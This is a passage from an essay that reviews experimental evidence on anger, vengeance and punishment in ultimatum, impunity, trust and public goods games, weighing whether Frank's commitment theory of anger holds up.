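Refusals stayed above half when only the proposer or only the experimenter was observing. They fell to 31% when no one was, so concern about what other people might think explains much of the refusing but leaves a sizeable share unexplained.

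Ma and colleagues attribute the remainder to negative emotions, but another of their results makes this less certain. They also asked the students how they would respond to a range of offers, with no money involved. In the fully private condition, 36% would have refused 2 yuan out of 10, and 26% would have refused 9 out of 10. Anger is an unlikely reason to refuse nine-tenths of the money. Some students may have held to a principle of equal shares, and others may not have thought carefully about hypothetical offers.

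Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found that people rarely refused unfair offers when refusing couldn't reduce the proposer's payoff, as in the impunity game. In a Utrecht laboratory, 156 students, half of them proposers and half responders, played 48 rounds with changing partners. Proposers chose between an equal split and one that gave them 80%. They didn't know whether they were playing the ultimatum game or the impunity game, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game, yet they reported being angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game.

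Some earlier impunity experiments had also found few refusals. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed the difference to wording, because one of those experiments had not described the choice as accepting or rejecting an offer. Buskens and colleagues did describe it that way and still found few refusals. A more likely reason is that their responders each made dozens of choices, and a gesture that seems worth 2 yuan once may seem pointless by the twentieth time. The offers in Utrecht also came from real people in the same laboratory.

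*Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) reports the newest and largest comparison, from two online experiments with 2,572 participants in the United States. Players divided 10 cents in the first experiment and 10 pence in the second, and responders stated the least they would accept before seeing any offer. In the first experiment, responders demanded an average of 3.96 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.08 in the private impunity game. The gap was similar in the second, at 4.04 and 3.39 pence. When the instructions asked people to do what they thought was morally right, the average demand rose to 4.23 in the impunity game but barely changed in the ultimatum game.

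Stating a demand in advance leaves less room for emotion than reacting to an insulting offer. So people can plan to refuse because they think they ought to, even when refusing gains them nothing. At these stakes, though, acting on principle costs only a few cents, and telling people to act morally also gives them a strong hint about what the experimenter wants.

These experiments are less direct evidence about anger than the researchers suggest, because refusing an offer in the impunity game hurts only the person who refuses. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' formula for an angry person's utility, a responder offered 2 out of 10 gets 2 − θ × frustration × 8 if she accepts and 0 − θ × frustration × 8 if she refuses, where θ is how prone she is to anger. The proposer keeps 8 either way, so accepting is better by 2 however large θ is. In the ultimatum game, refusing would take the 8 away from the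 proposer, so a responder with a large enough θ would refuse.

So someone who wants revenge should refuse in the ultimatum game and accept in the impunity game, which is roughly what the Utrecht responders did. Their behaviour counts against the simpler idea that anger makes people refuse no matter what refusing achieves. Buskens and colleagues present their result as evidence for social preferences over emotion, but the social preferences they have in mind include a wish to see bad behaviour punished. They tentatively favour this explanation over a dislike of inequality. A wish to punish, provoked by bad treatment, is very close to what Frank meant by anger.

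### Punishment that the target never discovers

A cleaner test of vengeance would use punishment that harms its target but teaches no lesson. Crockett and colleagues ran such a test in Zurich, using a trust game in which 111 young men played the punisher. The punisher and a bystander each had 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to a third player, the trustee. Any money they sent was multiplied, and the trustee could return 0%, 25% or 50% of it. The punisher then received another 5 francs, which he could spend on punishment. For every 0.10 francs he spent, the trustee lost 0.20.

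In the open condition, the trustee received a letter about the punishment. In the hidden condition, he lost the money but never heard why. He couldn't infer the punishment from his final payment because he didn't know how much he had received at first. Punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. The researchers had collected real decisions from trustees beforehand, so they did not need to deceive anyone. Each punisher played 54 games against different people, and one game, drawn at random, determined his pay.

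Punishers spent more to punish trustees who had returned nothing than those who had returned a fair share, even when the punishment was hidden from the trustee. They spent still more when the trustee would find out. In some games a computer chose the trustee's return, and the same low return then received less hidden punishment. Neither a dislike of unequal payoffs nor spite, in the sense of enjoying someone else's loss, can explain that difference.

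Punishers also paid to hurt trustees who had cheated the bystander, but less often and with smaller sums. When punishment was hidden, the gap in punishment between deliberate and computer-made returns was larger if the punisher was the victim. Being the victim seems to strengthen the wish for revenge in particular, since it made no clear difference to how much extra people would pay for the trustee to find out.

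When the researchers asked about motives afterwards, the punishers rated deterrence 3.06 out of 5 on average and retribution only 1.75. Those who rated deterrence highly spent more on open punishment relative to hidden punishment. The punishers' ratings of retribution were unrelated to their spending on hidden punishment or to anything else they did. They may have been unaware of a retributive motive or unwilling to admit it. Either way, a survey of why people punish would underestimate vengeance.

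The extra spending on open punishment might come from a wish to deter, but it could also be part of the revenge. Avengers in fiction, from *Hamlet* to *The Count of Monte Cristo*, take great trouble to ensure the culprit knows who is punishing him and why, even if he is about to die and can learn nothing from it. Crockett and colleagues accept that they may therefore have underestimated the retributive part. They may also have overestimated it, because the punishers entered their choices on a computer that recorded them for the researchers, and the students in Hefei refused far more often when they thought anyone at all would know.

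### Does anger do the work?

According to *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) argue that responders reject low offers out of resentment. Responders take a low offer as an insult, because a proposer would make one only to somebody he expects to accept it. This resentment would be well founded in Nowak and colleagues' model, where proposers make their lowest offers to people with a record of accepting them.

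Responders also refuse low offers much less often when they think they are playing against a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. Anger could explain this, since it is difficult to feel insulted by a program. Brain imaging is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that activity in the anterior insula, which many researchers link to negative emotion, was associated with refusing unfair offers. Other studies have found activity in reward-related regions while people punish, which might mean that revenge is pleasant. But Crockett and colleagues warn that the same regions respond when people anticipate distant benefits, perhaps including those of deterrence, and sometimes when they face something unpleasant.

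Correlations like these can't show that anger causes punishment, because an unfair offer might produce both independently. Experiments that deliberately make people angry are more informative. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reviews several, which found that people punish more when made angry. It also cites work by Seip and colleagues in which anger at unfairness triggered punishment but merely recognizing the unfairness did not.

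Giving people another way to show their anger changes what they do. Xiao and Houser (2005) let some responders send a message to the proposer along with their decision, and those responders refused unfair offers less often. This might look like letting off steam. However, the experiment in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* separated the two possibilities in a prisoner's dilemma, and people punished less only if the offender would hear about their feelings. Expressing the feelings privately made no difference. (Dickinson and Masclet, whom the same paper discusses, did find that venting reduces punishment in a public goods game.)

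Words probably work as a substitute because they hurt. People dividing money give more when they know the recipient can write to them afterwards. If so, anger drives people to make the offender feel it by any means available, which need not be one that costs them money. This weakens anger as a deterrent, because a proposer who doesn't mind rude notes has less to fear from a responder who can send one instead of rejecting the offer.

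Other findings suggest that anger may explain only a small part of why people refuse unfair offers. Buskens and colleagues attached electrodes to the faces of some responders to detect even slight frowns. Unfair offers produced a little more frowning, but a responder who frowned was no more likely to refuse. Responders whose resting brain activity suggested a tendency to anger did not refuse more often either. But responders who cared about other people's payoffs refused 46% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 27% for more individualistic responders. The evidence on anger is thin, though, because each responder received only about 20 unfair offers and the researchers asked about feelings only after all the rounds.

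*A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* used a neural network, trained on people's classifications of emotions, to estimate what responders felt. Among those who refused, sadness was the most likely emotion (13.5%), followed by disappointment and disgust. Anger was fifth (10.3%). *I'm Worth More than That* (Dunn, Makarova and colleagues, 2010) found that people who generally have more positive feelings and fewer negative ones refused more unfair offers, the opposite of what we would expect if people refused because they lost their temper. The researchers think these people believe they deserve better.

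That last result is less damaging to the commitment theory than it first appears. A calm person with a high opinion of herself may be slow to anger in general and still become furious when someone tries to cheat her. And if a settled sense of her own worth is enough to make her refuse any offer below what she thinks she is worth, it can commit her even without anger, just as the theory says anger does.

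Inequality is another possible explanation for punishment, besides anger. Live Science's *We Punish Out of a Desire for Fairness, Not Revenge* describes an experiment in which one player could steal 20 cents from another. If the theft left the thief no richer than the victim, victims punished at about the same rate as when nothing was stolen. If it made the thief richer than the victim, punishment more than doubled. The theft alone was therefore not enough to increase punishment much, at least when only 20 cents was taken. But inequality doesn't fully explain punishment either. In the Zurich experiment with computer-made returns, people punished a deliberate wrong more than an accidental one that left everyone with the same amounts as the deliberate one. Perhaps victims find it easier to forgive a thief who has less than they do.

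### Confusion, demand and bystanders

Participants might instead punish because they don't understand the games. Burton-Chellew and West (2013) argued that apparent generosity in public goods games comes from confusion, and the same could be true of punishment. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a reply by Colin Camerer, who found flaws in the method and listed other results that confusion could not explain. They add that many people also give up money for others in experiments that involve no game, only a choice of how much each person gets. Confusion is even less plausible for hidden punishment in Zurich, since everyone had passed the quiz. Confusion also doesn't easily explain why people would treat a deliberate return differently from one that a computer had made.

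Pedersen and colleagues worry more about what third-party punishment games encourage people to do. In these games, a bystander watches one player treat another unfairly. Punishing is usually the only action open to him, so any mistake counts as punishment. He often has to respond to a series of possible offers that differ only in how unfair they are, so he can more or less tell what the experimenter is interested in. And because he answers before anything has happened, he has to guess how angry he would be, which people are bad at.

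Their own experiment, with 315 students in Miami, avoided these problems. A computer script posing as a fellow player took either $4 or nothing from another player's $5. The student was either the victim or a witness. In the next round, the student could give the taker money, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for each dollar removed from the taker's new $5. Nobody mentioned punishment, and no third player was watching.

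Of the 61 victims of the theft, 21 punished the taker, and 13 of those removed at least $4, enough to wipe out the taker's gain. Only 2 of 65 witnesses removed that much, and witnesses as a group did not punish to any significant degree. Victims rated their anger at 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.42 for students the taker had taken nothing from. Once the researchers had allowed for envy, witnesses of the theft were hardly angrier than witnesses of fair treatment, although they judged the theft as harshly as the victims did.

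This is evidence against the idea that people punish on behalf of strangers, but the commitment theory mainly requires victims to retaliate, and victims did. The match between who was angry and who punished also supports anger as the motive. However, the victims may have had something to gain. The students did not know how many rounds there would be, so a victim could have been teaching the taker not to steal from him again. The criticisms also apply in part to the hidden-punishment experiment. Its punishers reacted to real decisions rather than imagined ones, but they played 54 similar games in which punishing was the only action available.

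### Habits from a world with witnesses

Jordan and Rand (2020) explain punishment that nobody observes as a habit. In everyday life someone is usually watching, or may hear about it later, so people come to act as though their reputation were at stake. Punishing selfishness is a good way to look trustworthy, especially for people who have no better way. In their anonymous online experiments, participants felt more outrage at a stranger's selfishness, and punished it more, when they could not share money with someone themselves. This pattern would be expected if participants were trying to impress an audience, even though they had none.

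It hardly matters to Smith whether Jones would go to court out of rage or out of habit, as long as he would still go when he knows that nobody in his new city will ever hear about the briefcase. In Hefei, refusals fell from more than half to under a third once the students could be sure that their choice was private, which suggests that many people drop the habit when nobody will find out. Jordan and Rand's results also concern wrongs done to other people, and results from the Miami students suggest that victims react more strongly than bystanders.

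The same objection has an evolutionary version. In an item from the British Psychological Society, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby points out that our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew everybody, so they would almost never have punished anyone anonymously. A laboratory with strangers and sealed envelopes may then trigger reactions that evolved for a quite different setting. Akdeniz and van Veelen answer a similar argument about cooperation. They think one-off encounters may have been rare in the distant past, but that this has not been established. Even people who meet every day may very seldom have a chance to do each other a serious wrong, so an encounter that offers one is nearly a one-off. People in experiments also adjust their cooperation quite accurately to the odds of meeting again, which they should find difficult if they had evolved to ignore the difference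 between one-off and repeated encounters.

The disposition to punish varies a great deal from place to place. Henrich and Henrich ran the ultimatum game in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji and with students at Emory University in Atlanta. Every student rejected offers of zero, but most of the villagers accepted them. Rejecting zero costs the responder nothing and takes everything from the proposer, so the villagers who accepted chose not to punish even when it was free.

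The villagers made fairly equal offers, so they had little reason to expect bad ones. This counts against explaining their forbearance with Dufwenberg and colleagues' model, in which people who expect bad treatment feel no frustration when they get it. Fear of refusal can't explain the villagers' offers either. In a larger comparison by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, described by the British Psychological Society, people in every society were more likely to punish less equal sharing. Their overall willingness to punish differed widely between societies, so a proposer who had learned what to expect in Atlanta would badly misjudge his chances on Yasawa.

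## Can others see anger coming, and do they give way to it?

A proposer who moved from Atlanta to Yasawa could learn the local customs in time, but Smith has the harder task of judging one man's temper before anything has provoked it. Frank's argument holds only if Smith can do this at least roughly and placid people have some trouble passing for furious ones.

### Guessing from a photograph

In *Predictably angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2018) asked observers to pick out people who had refused a low offer, using photographs taken before those people knew what game they would play. According to the longer working paper of the same title (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014), the researchers photographed 131 students in Tilburg, who looked straight into the camera with a neutral expression. Each student then played the responder in an ultimatum game, in which a proposer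 with €9 to divide could offer either €5 or €2. Everyone offered €5 accepted it, while 20 of the 69 offered €2 refused. Webcams filmed some of the responders as they decided.

Observers in Amsterdam, who were unlikely to know any of these students, then saw pairs of photographs. One person in each pair had refused €2 and the other had accepted it, and the observers earned money for picking the refuser. They were right 54.8% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the "10% better" in the published article means about five extra correct answers in every hundred. Observers did as well after seeing the photographs for one second as for five. Others watched silent clips of the same students reading printer instructions aloud or acting out emotions. They were right only 51.7% of the time, which could easily be luck.

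If observers were detecting anger, they should have done best with the refusers who got angriest. Face-reading software measured anger just after the low offer in only 25 responders, only six of them refusers. The refusers looked angrier, though not by enough to rule out chance. Facial asymmetry best predicted anger among these 25, so the researchers used it to estimate the anger of the other 44. Observers who saw photographs identified the angriest refusers by this measure 61.8% of the time.

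That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Observers tended to pick the more lopsided face, and the researchers had classed some refusers as angry largely because their faces were lopsided, so observers would be expected to do well with those refusers. Asymmetry was itself linked to refusing, since someone who always chose the more asymmetric face would have been right 69% of the time. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that asymmetry reflects disturbances in early development that also make impulses harder to control, but they regard the explanation as unsettled.

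Responders also played a second game, in which they stated in advance which offers they would accept. Observers could not tell who had set a high minimum, and were right 50.5% of the time. This makes sense if people's temper shows in their faces but their principles don't. That is a disadvantage for someone whose commitment rests on a settled sense of what she deserves, because strangers can't see it in her face.

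### Is a small edge enough?

Van Leeuwen and colleagues think 55% accuracy could matter a great deal, citing evolutionary models by Dekel and colleagues and by Nowak and colleagues. But in Dekel and colleagues' work, the signals that upset stable outcomes were rare and fully revealed an opponent's preferences. A photograph gives a vague hint every time, which is closer to the kind of signal that Pardo showed can leave a strict equilibrium undisturbed.

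In the Tilburg game, a proposer who offers €5 keeps €4 for certain. If he offers €2, he keeps €7 unless the responder refuses, so the low offer earns him more on average unless the chance of refusal is above 43%. In Tilburg it was 29%. If every face either looks angry or doesn't, and looks correctly predict whether a responder will refuse 55% of the time, then a responder who looks angry has a 33% chance of refusing. By this rough estimate, a proposer who cares only about money should still offer her €2.

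Now suppose refusers are common enough that proposers do go by looks, offering €5 to people who look angry and €2 to everyone else. A refuser gets €5 the 55% of the time that proposers read her correctly and nothing otherwise, averaging €2.75. A person who accepts anything gets €5 the 45% of the time that proposers misread her and €2 otherwise, averaging €3.35. Refusers therefore do worse, and would do better only if proposers read people correctly more than 62.5% of the time. Observers came close to that rate with the angriest refusers, and anyone who went by asymmetry alone would have exceeded it.

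The smaller the low offer, the less accurately proposers need to identify a refuser, because she gives up less when they misread her. With 55% accuracy, she would come out ahead if the low offer were below about 90 cents. So proposers' judgments from a glance at a stranger's resting face could help sustain a habit of refusing very small offers, but they are not accurate enough to make refusing €2 worthwhile.

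People usually have more evidence than a photograph. Jones's neighbours may have watched him deal with a careless driver or an overcharging plumber. But then they are relying largely on his reputation, which he could have earned without anger.

### What a scowl adds

The Tilburg students looked neutral in their photographs because nothing had happened yet, but in real disputes people often glare while they make their demands. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, 2014), proposers in an ultimatum game watched a film clip of a responder who looked either angry or neutral. The clip came with a written threat, and the responder demanded either an equal split or 70% of the money. The angry face raised offers when the responder demanded 70% but made no difference when the responder demanded half.

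This pattern fits the commitment theory well. Proposers already had good reason to believe that someone would refuse less than half, so anger made little difference. They had more reason to doubt the demand for 70%, and anger made it more believable. The result also confirms that anger can support an unfair demand, as the four-euro game suggested.

The experiment by Reed and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that angry expressions are honest signals. The responders in the clips were actors who never had to decide whether to refuse anything, as van Leeuwen and colleagues point out. Proposers gave way to acted expressions, which if anything suggests that faking works. The Tilburg students also acted out anger for ten seconds on video, and those who later accepted €2 looked just as angry as those who refused it.

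Proposers may also respond to the wrong features. In an experiment by Jaschke and colleagues (2013), which van Leeuwen and colleagues discuss, proposers offered more to responders who looked trustworthy, although looking trustworthy was unrelated to how much a responder would accept.

An angry face may mainly advertise strength. Sell, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), who see anger as a system for bargaining over how others treat us, found that each component of the expression, such as the lowered brow, makes a person look physically stronger. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* (Zhang, 2018) proposes that the face conveys both strength and a willingness to use it. Bodybuilders emphasise their muscles on stage without frightening the audience, because nobody expects them to attack, and a threat of force from someone who is plainly weak is not very alarming either.

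A display of strength might be honest for a different reason from a display of commitment. Zhang draws on a model by the biologist Magnus Enquist in which any animal can give a strong or a weak threat signal without effort. A weak animal that gives the strong signal will scare off other weak animals, but strong opponents will attack it. If the harm from these attacks outweighs the gain from bluffing, weak animals do better to signal honestly. For people, this implies that an angry face should provoke strong men more than weak men. Zhang knew of no test of that prediction.

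The responder's physical strength can't easily explain why proposers gave way in Reed and colleagues' experiment, since the responder could only refuse the money. But the proposers' reaction might still be left over from situations in which an angry person could hit them.

### Threats that make themselves believable

Someone can also simply say that he will retaliate. *Frustration and Anger in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2016) develops the general theory behind the formula for an angry person's utility used in the threat experiment with the $13 and $3 payoffs. As before, frustration is the gap between what someone expected and the best he can still get.

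In one example, Ann can offer Bob an equal split, which gives them 2 each, or a greedy split, which gives her 3 and him 1. Bob can refuse only the greedy split, and if he does, both get nothing. By refusing, he gives up 1 and takes 3 from Ann. In the model, taking 3 from her is worth θ × frustration × 3 to him, where θ is how prone he is to anger. If θ is 0.5, he refuses whenever his frustration is above two-thirds.

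Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60% chance of a greedy offer, which he plans to accept. His expected payoff is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. When the greedy offer arrives, he can still get 1, so his frustration is 0.4 and he accepts.

Now suppose he first tells Ann that he will refuse a greedy offer. He thinks she believes him, so he puts the chance of a greedy offer at only 10%. He expects 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, since he plans to refuse a greedy offer and get nothing. If she makes one anyway, his frustration is 0.8 and he refuses. His temper is the same as before, but making the threat has raised his expectations enough that he carries it out.

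If the threat is only half believed, and lowers the chance of a greedy offer only to 25%, Bob cannot settle on a plan and so cannot be sure what he will do. If he plans to accept a greedy offer, he expects 1.75 overall, so getting one will make him angry enough to refuse it. If he plans to refuse, he expects only 1.5, so a greedy offer won't make him angry enough to carry out his plan.

The threat does nothing if Ann shrugs it off and Bob knows it, because he will then expect a greedy offer and accept it.

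To deter, anger also has to be directed at the right person. Battigalli and colleagues describe a handyman who hits his thumb with a hammer while his apprentice stands by. In the simplest version of their model, he may take his anger out on the apprentice, which deters nobody because the apprentice could not have prevented the accident. In other versions, people direct their anger only at those whose actions or intentions caused the disappointment. Persson (2018) found that unexpected losses upset people without changing how they behaved, which fits these versions better than the simplest one.

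### When people send real threats

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the account with 294 participants, who each played 20 rounds with changing partners. They played the game with the $13 and $3 payoffs and variants of it. Grabbing always offered the first player $10 more than sharing, but punishing cost the second player between $1 and $5, depending on the variant. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first a message in his own words, and 54% of these messages were threats.

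First players shared 58% of the time when second players could send messages and 41% when they could not. In the simplest version of the game, first players shared after 66% of threats and 46% of other messages. When first players grabbed, second players who had made a threat punished them 43% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had sent another message. Results were similar in a version where the second player could write only after the first had made one move towards grabbing.

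People who send threats may simply be those who would have punished anyway. Participants chose for themselves whether to threaten, and second players punished 30% of grabs whether or not messages were possible. But first players who grab despite a threat may differ from other first players, so Dufwenberg and colleagues also looked at what second players planned to do before they knew the first player's choice. In a regression from the earlier draft, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), *Threats*, the chance to send messages raised the stated probability of punishing by about 6 percentage points. This is much smaller than the gap between people who threatened and people who didn't, so much of that gap probably comes from who chose to threaten.

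The evidence for the role of frustration is better. Second players who had expected the first player to share were more likely to punish a grab, even though the payoffs they were choosing between were the same whatever they had expected.

First players seem to have taken the threats too seriously. In the version where a first player gets $7 by sharing and $17 by grabbing, grabbing earns more on average unless the chance of punishment is above 59%. Across the simpler games with messages, first players estimated that chance at 60% on average, but second players estimated their own chance of punishing at only 45%. When the simpler games were played without messages, second players punished 65% of grabs if it cost them $1 and 8% if it cost them $5.

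Threats moved money from first players to second players, but they also reduced the share of games that ended in punishment from about 18% to 13%. Each punishment destroyed $20, so the average pair gained about a dollar.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results, according to the review in *Threats*. Croson and colleagues (2003) found that responders who threatened to reject low offers received better offers and were also more likely to reject low ones. In an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), however, people had to choose between carrying out a threat and backing down in only five cases, too few to settle much, and only one person carried out the threat.

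### Pretending to be angry

If an actor's scowl can raise offers, ordinary bargainers might also gain by faking anger. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) had people negotiate with a computer program that they took for a person. Participants conceded more when the program's messages were angry, apparently because they thought the other side had reached its limit. Later research found that anger does not win concessions from people who have a good alternative to a deal or who think the anger is insincere.

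People can sometimes tell when anger is faked. Côté and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, compared anger that negotiators felt with anger they only displayed. In the experiment that Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool* describes, participants watched a film of a potential buyer and then set a price for a car. They asked for less from a buyer who seemed truly angry than from a neutral one, but more from a buyer who was faking anger.

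The actor also produced the successful anger on purpose, so this result supports the theory less than it seems to. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* explains that he recalled something that had really made him angry. A bargainer who can do this can get around the difficulty of faking anger, but risks becoming angry enough to wreck the deal.

Feigned anger does less well when two real people bargain for money. In *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, Jang and Bottom offered buyers a bonus for seeming angry while they negotiated a software contract. The angry buyers won no better terms. The two sides then agreed on how to carry out the contract, and sellers privately chose how much to invest in the project's success. Sellers who had seen more anger thought the buyer less kind and invested less, but this is only a correlation. Sellers whose buyers were told to act angry did not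 invest significantly less than the others, perhaps because many of those buyers hardly tried.

Eleven of the 37 buyers whom Jang and Bottom had asked to act angry earned no bonus, because the seller saw so little anger in them. In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary negotiations, and their choices implied that they valued not having to send angry messages more than all the points at stake. Many people apparently dislike faking anger, which may do more to keep mimics rare than any difficulty in making an angry face.

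Faking anger can also have lasting effects that hurt the person who does it. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna and colleagues, 2016) reports four studies in which feigned anger gained little in the bargaining itself but created real anger and reduced trust on both sides. According to WashU's *It doesn't pay to play angry when negotiating*, people who had faked anger later gave their counterparts $30.41 out of $50, compared with about $21 or $22 from people who had acted neutral or happy. The researchers attribute the extra generosity to guilt.

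Most of these drawbacks arise because the two sides still have to deal with each other. Someone bargaining with a stranger he will never see again doesn't face half-hearted work or need to make amends. In such one-time encounters, the commitment theory also depends most on anger being hard to fake.

### Provoking a rival

A visible temper can be a weakness if others know how to provoke it. In the 2006 World Cup final, Italy's Marco Materazzi insulted Zinedine Zidane's sister. Zidane head-butted him and was sent off, and Italy won the match. *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions* (Gneezy and Imas, 2014) tested whether people deliberately anger their rivals when anger will make those rivals perform worse.

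Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy* describes two experiments. In the first, 140 young men competed in pairs for $5 to see who could squeeze a device harder. In the second, 120 played a computerised duel, taking turns to either shoot or step closer for a better shot. Before the deciding contest, one man in each pair could make the other do up to 20 minutes of dull, unpaid office work, and he earned 50 cents for every five minutes he assigned.

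Anger made men squeeze harder in the contest of strength but shoot too early in the duel. Of the men who had just learned they would have to do the full 20 minutes of work, 70% fired first, compared with 25% of those with less work. On average, assigning an opponent the full 20 minutes cost a man $1.45 in the contest of strength and gained him 28 cents in the duel, and the men seem to have anticipated this.

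| Work assigned to the rival | Contest of strength | Duel |
|---|---|---|
| Full 20 minutes | 45% | 63% |
| None | 20% | 6% |

The prospect of an angry opponent restrained some men when his anger would hurt them, as the commitment theory predicts, though 45% still assigned the full 20 minutes of work. When anger would hurt only the angry man, the prospect of it encouraged opponents to provoke him. Both experiments used only men. Gneezy said this was because women's emotions vary more, but in Dell'Amore (2014), *Men Anger Opponents on Purpose*, the anthropologist Kathryn Clancy objects that men's hormones vary at least as much with circumstances.

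Anger seems to make people worse at strategy in general. *Anger and Strategic Behavior* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers made some participants angry before a guessing game that rewards thinking ahead about other people's choices. The angry participants reasoned less well and earned less. Anger may therefore be a good guarantee of revenge that needs only force or a simple refusal, such as turning down an offer, but a poorer guarantee of revenge that takes planning. A rival who can choose the contest will prefer one that requires planning.

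## Do people who retaliate end up better off?

People lose out when rivals can exploit their temper, and even those whose temper deters rivals lose something whenever deterrence fails. Both kinds of loss are consistent with the commitment theory if vengeful people still come out ahead on average. Checking this requires adding up gains and losses over many encounters, which researchers have tried to do with students playing for small sums and with men who had killed.

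### The highest earners seldom punished

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people from Boston-area colleges play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner; otherwise the computer assigned new partners. In each round, players could cooperate (pay 1 unit to give the partner 2, or 3 in a second version), defect (take 1 unit from the partner) or punish (pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4). In control sessions, players could not punish.

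The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% of choices to 52% in the first version, and from 43% to 60% in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly, because the losses from punishment roughly cancelled the gains from extra cooperation. Players who punished more earned less, and the five highest earners in the first version never punished.

To check whether the winners had simply met nicer partners, Dreber and colleagues looked at what people did just after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish. The trend in the first version implies that someone who always punished defections would earn about 0.8 units a round less than someone who never did, in a game where steady cooperation earns each player 1 unit a round.

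The winners did retaliate, but in a way that earned them a unit instead of costing them one. A calculating player would do the same without anger. Costly retaliation seldom restored cooperation, and it sometimes started an exchange of punishments that left both players with heavy losses.

The experiment is a poor test of the commitment theory, however. The theory predicts that a temper benefits its owner only if others know about it, and players knew nothing about a new partner's past. Aartner could learn of a player's temper only after he had defected and she had paid to punish him, and the average series lasted only three or four rounds.

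### Fifty rounds instead of ten

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that such games were too short for punishment to leave people better off. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes their 2008 experiment, which put 207 people into fixed groups of three to play a public goods game for either 10 or 50 rounds. Each token a player contributed returned half a token to every member of the group, and a player could give up one token to take three from someone else.

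In the ten-round games, groups that could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more per player but earned 4.7 fewer per round than groups that could not. In the fifty-round games, groups with punishment contributed 9.6 more and eventually earned about 3 more per round. Players who knew they had fifty rounds contributed more and punished more lightly from the beginning. Once everybody was contributing, maintaining the threat cost players very few tokens, at least until the last round, when earnings collapsed.

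This shows that people can gain from belonging to a group that punishes, but not that they gain from doing the punishing themselves. A member who contributes fully but leaves the punishing to others enjoys the same cooperation and keeps the tokens that punishing would have used.

The gain also seems to depend on accurate information about what others contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long public goods games in which players could monitor each other's contributions only imperfectly. Ordinary punishment lowered net earnings even in the long run, while very severe punishment left them about the same as in groups with no punishment.

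### When the target can hit back

In most of these public goods experiments, players who lost money to punishment could not retaliate against the punisher. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which they could. Players retaliated against about a quarter of the punishments they received. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and these groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish.

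The working paper *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) gives more detail for groups that changed every round. Adding punishment and counter-punishment raised average contributions only from 3.6 to 3.8 units out of 20. In a control session with one-sided punishment, they rose from 6.9 to 10.4. More than half of those who retaliated returned exactly as many points as they had received, and 13% returned more.

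*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether the long-run benefit of punishment that Gächter and his colleagues had found would last if players could take revenge. Groups of four students in Melbourne played 30 rounds. Some groups could not punish, some could punish once per round without the target learning who had done it, and some could keep punishing and retaliating for as long as anyone wished. Over the last 15 rounds, players earned an average of 22.7 units a round with no punishment, 27.7 with anonymous punishment and 24.3 with unlimited retaliation.

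Contributions were about as high with unlimited retaliation as with anonymous punishment. Players spent the money on feuds, which some kept up throughout, so spending on punishment never declined. With only ten groups in each condition, the gaps between 27.7 and 24.3 and between 24.3 and 22.7 could both be due to chance. Andrighetto and colleagues, however, compared their results with earlier ones and saw no sign that counter-punishment reduced cooperation when players kept fixed identities. Whether players could communicate mattered much more in their experiments.

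However, Nikiforakis's result is fairly good evidence that vengefulness deters punishment, since free riders who might retaliate were punished less. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014) reports the same effect among people who met only once. Bystanders were much less willing to punish selfish players who could take revenge, though selfish behaviour did not become more common as a result. But vengefulness can protect a cheat as easily as it protects an honest person, and nothing in the commitment theory rules this out.

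### Offences that never happen

Suppose 100 customers each have a chance to steal $50 from two shopkeepers, one placid and one vengeful. Twenty steal from the placid shopkeeper, who does nothing and loses $1,000. Only two steal from the vengeful one, who spends $100 pursuing each thief and loses $300 in total. She loses $700 less because her reputation prevented eighteen thefts. Someone who studied only the thefts that occurred would miss this benefit and might conclude that revenge is a mistake, because each theft cost her $150 but cost the placid shopkeeper only $50.

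Experimenters can measure some of this benefit by running control sessions without punishment, as Dreber and colleagues did. Cooperation rose from 21% in those sessions to 52% when players could punish, which measures how much defection the possibility of punishment prevented. But everyone shared that benefit, including the five top earners who never punished, so comparing players with one another doesn't reveal it. Punishment can have this effect even when people don't see it. *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2008), a working paper on an experiment with delayed punishment, reports that players kept cooperating before they could see any punishment.

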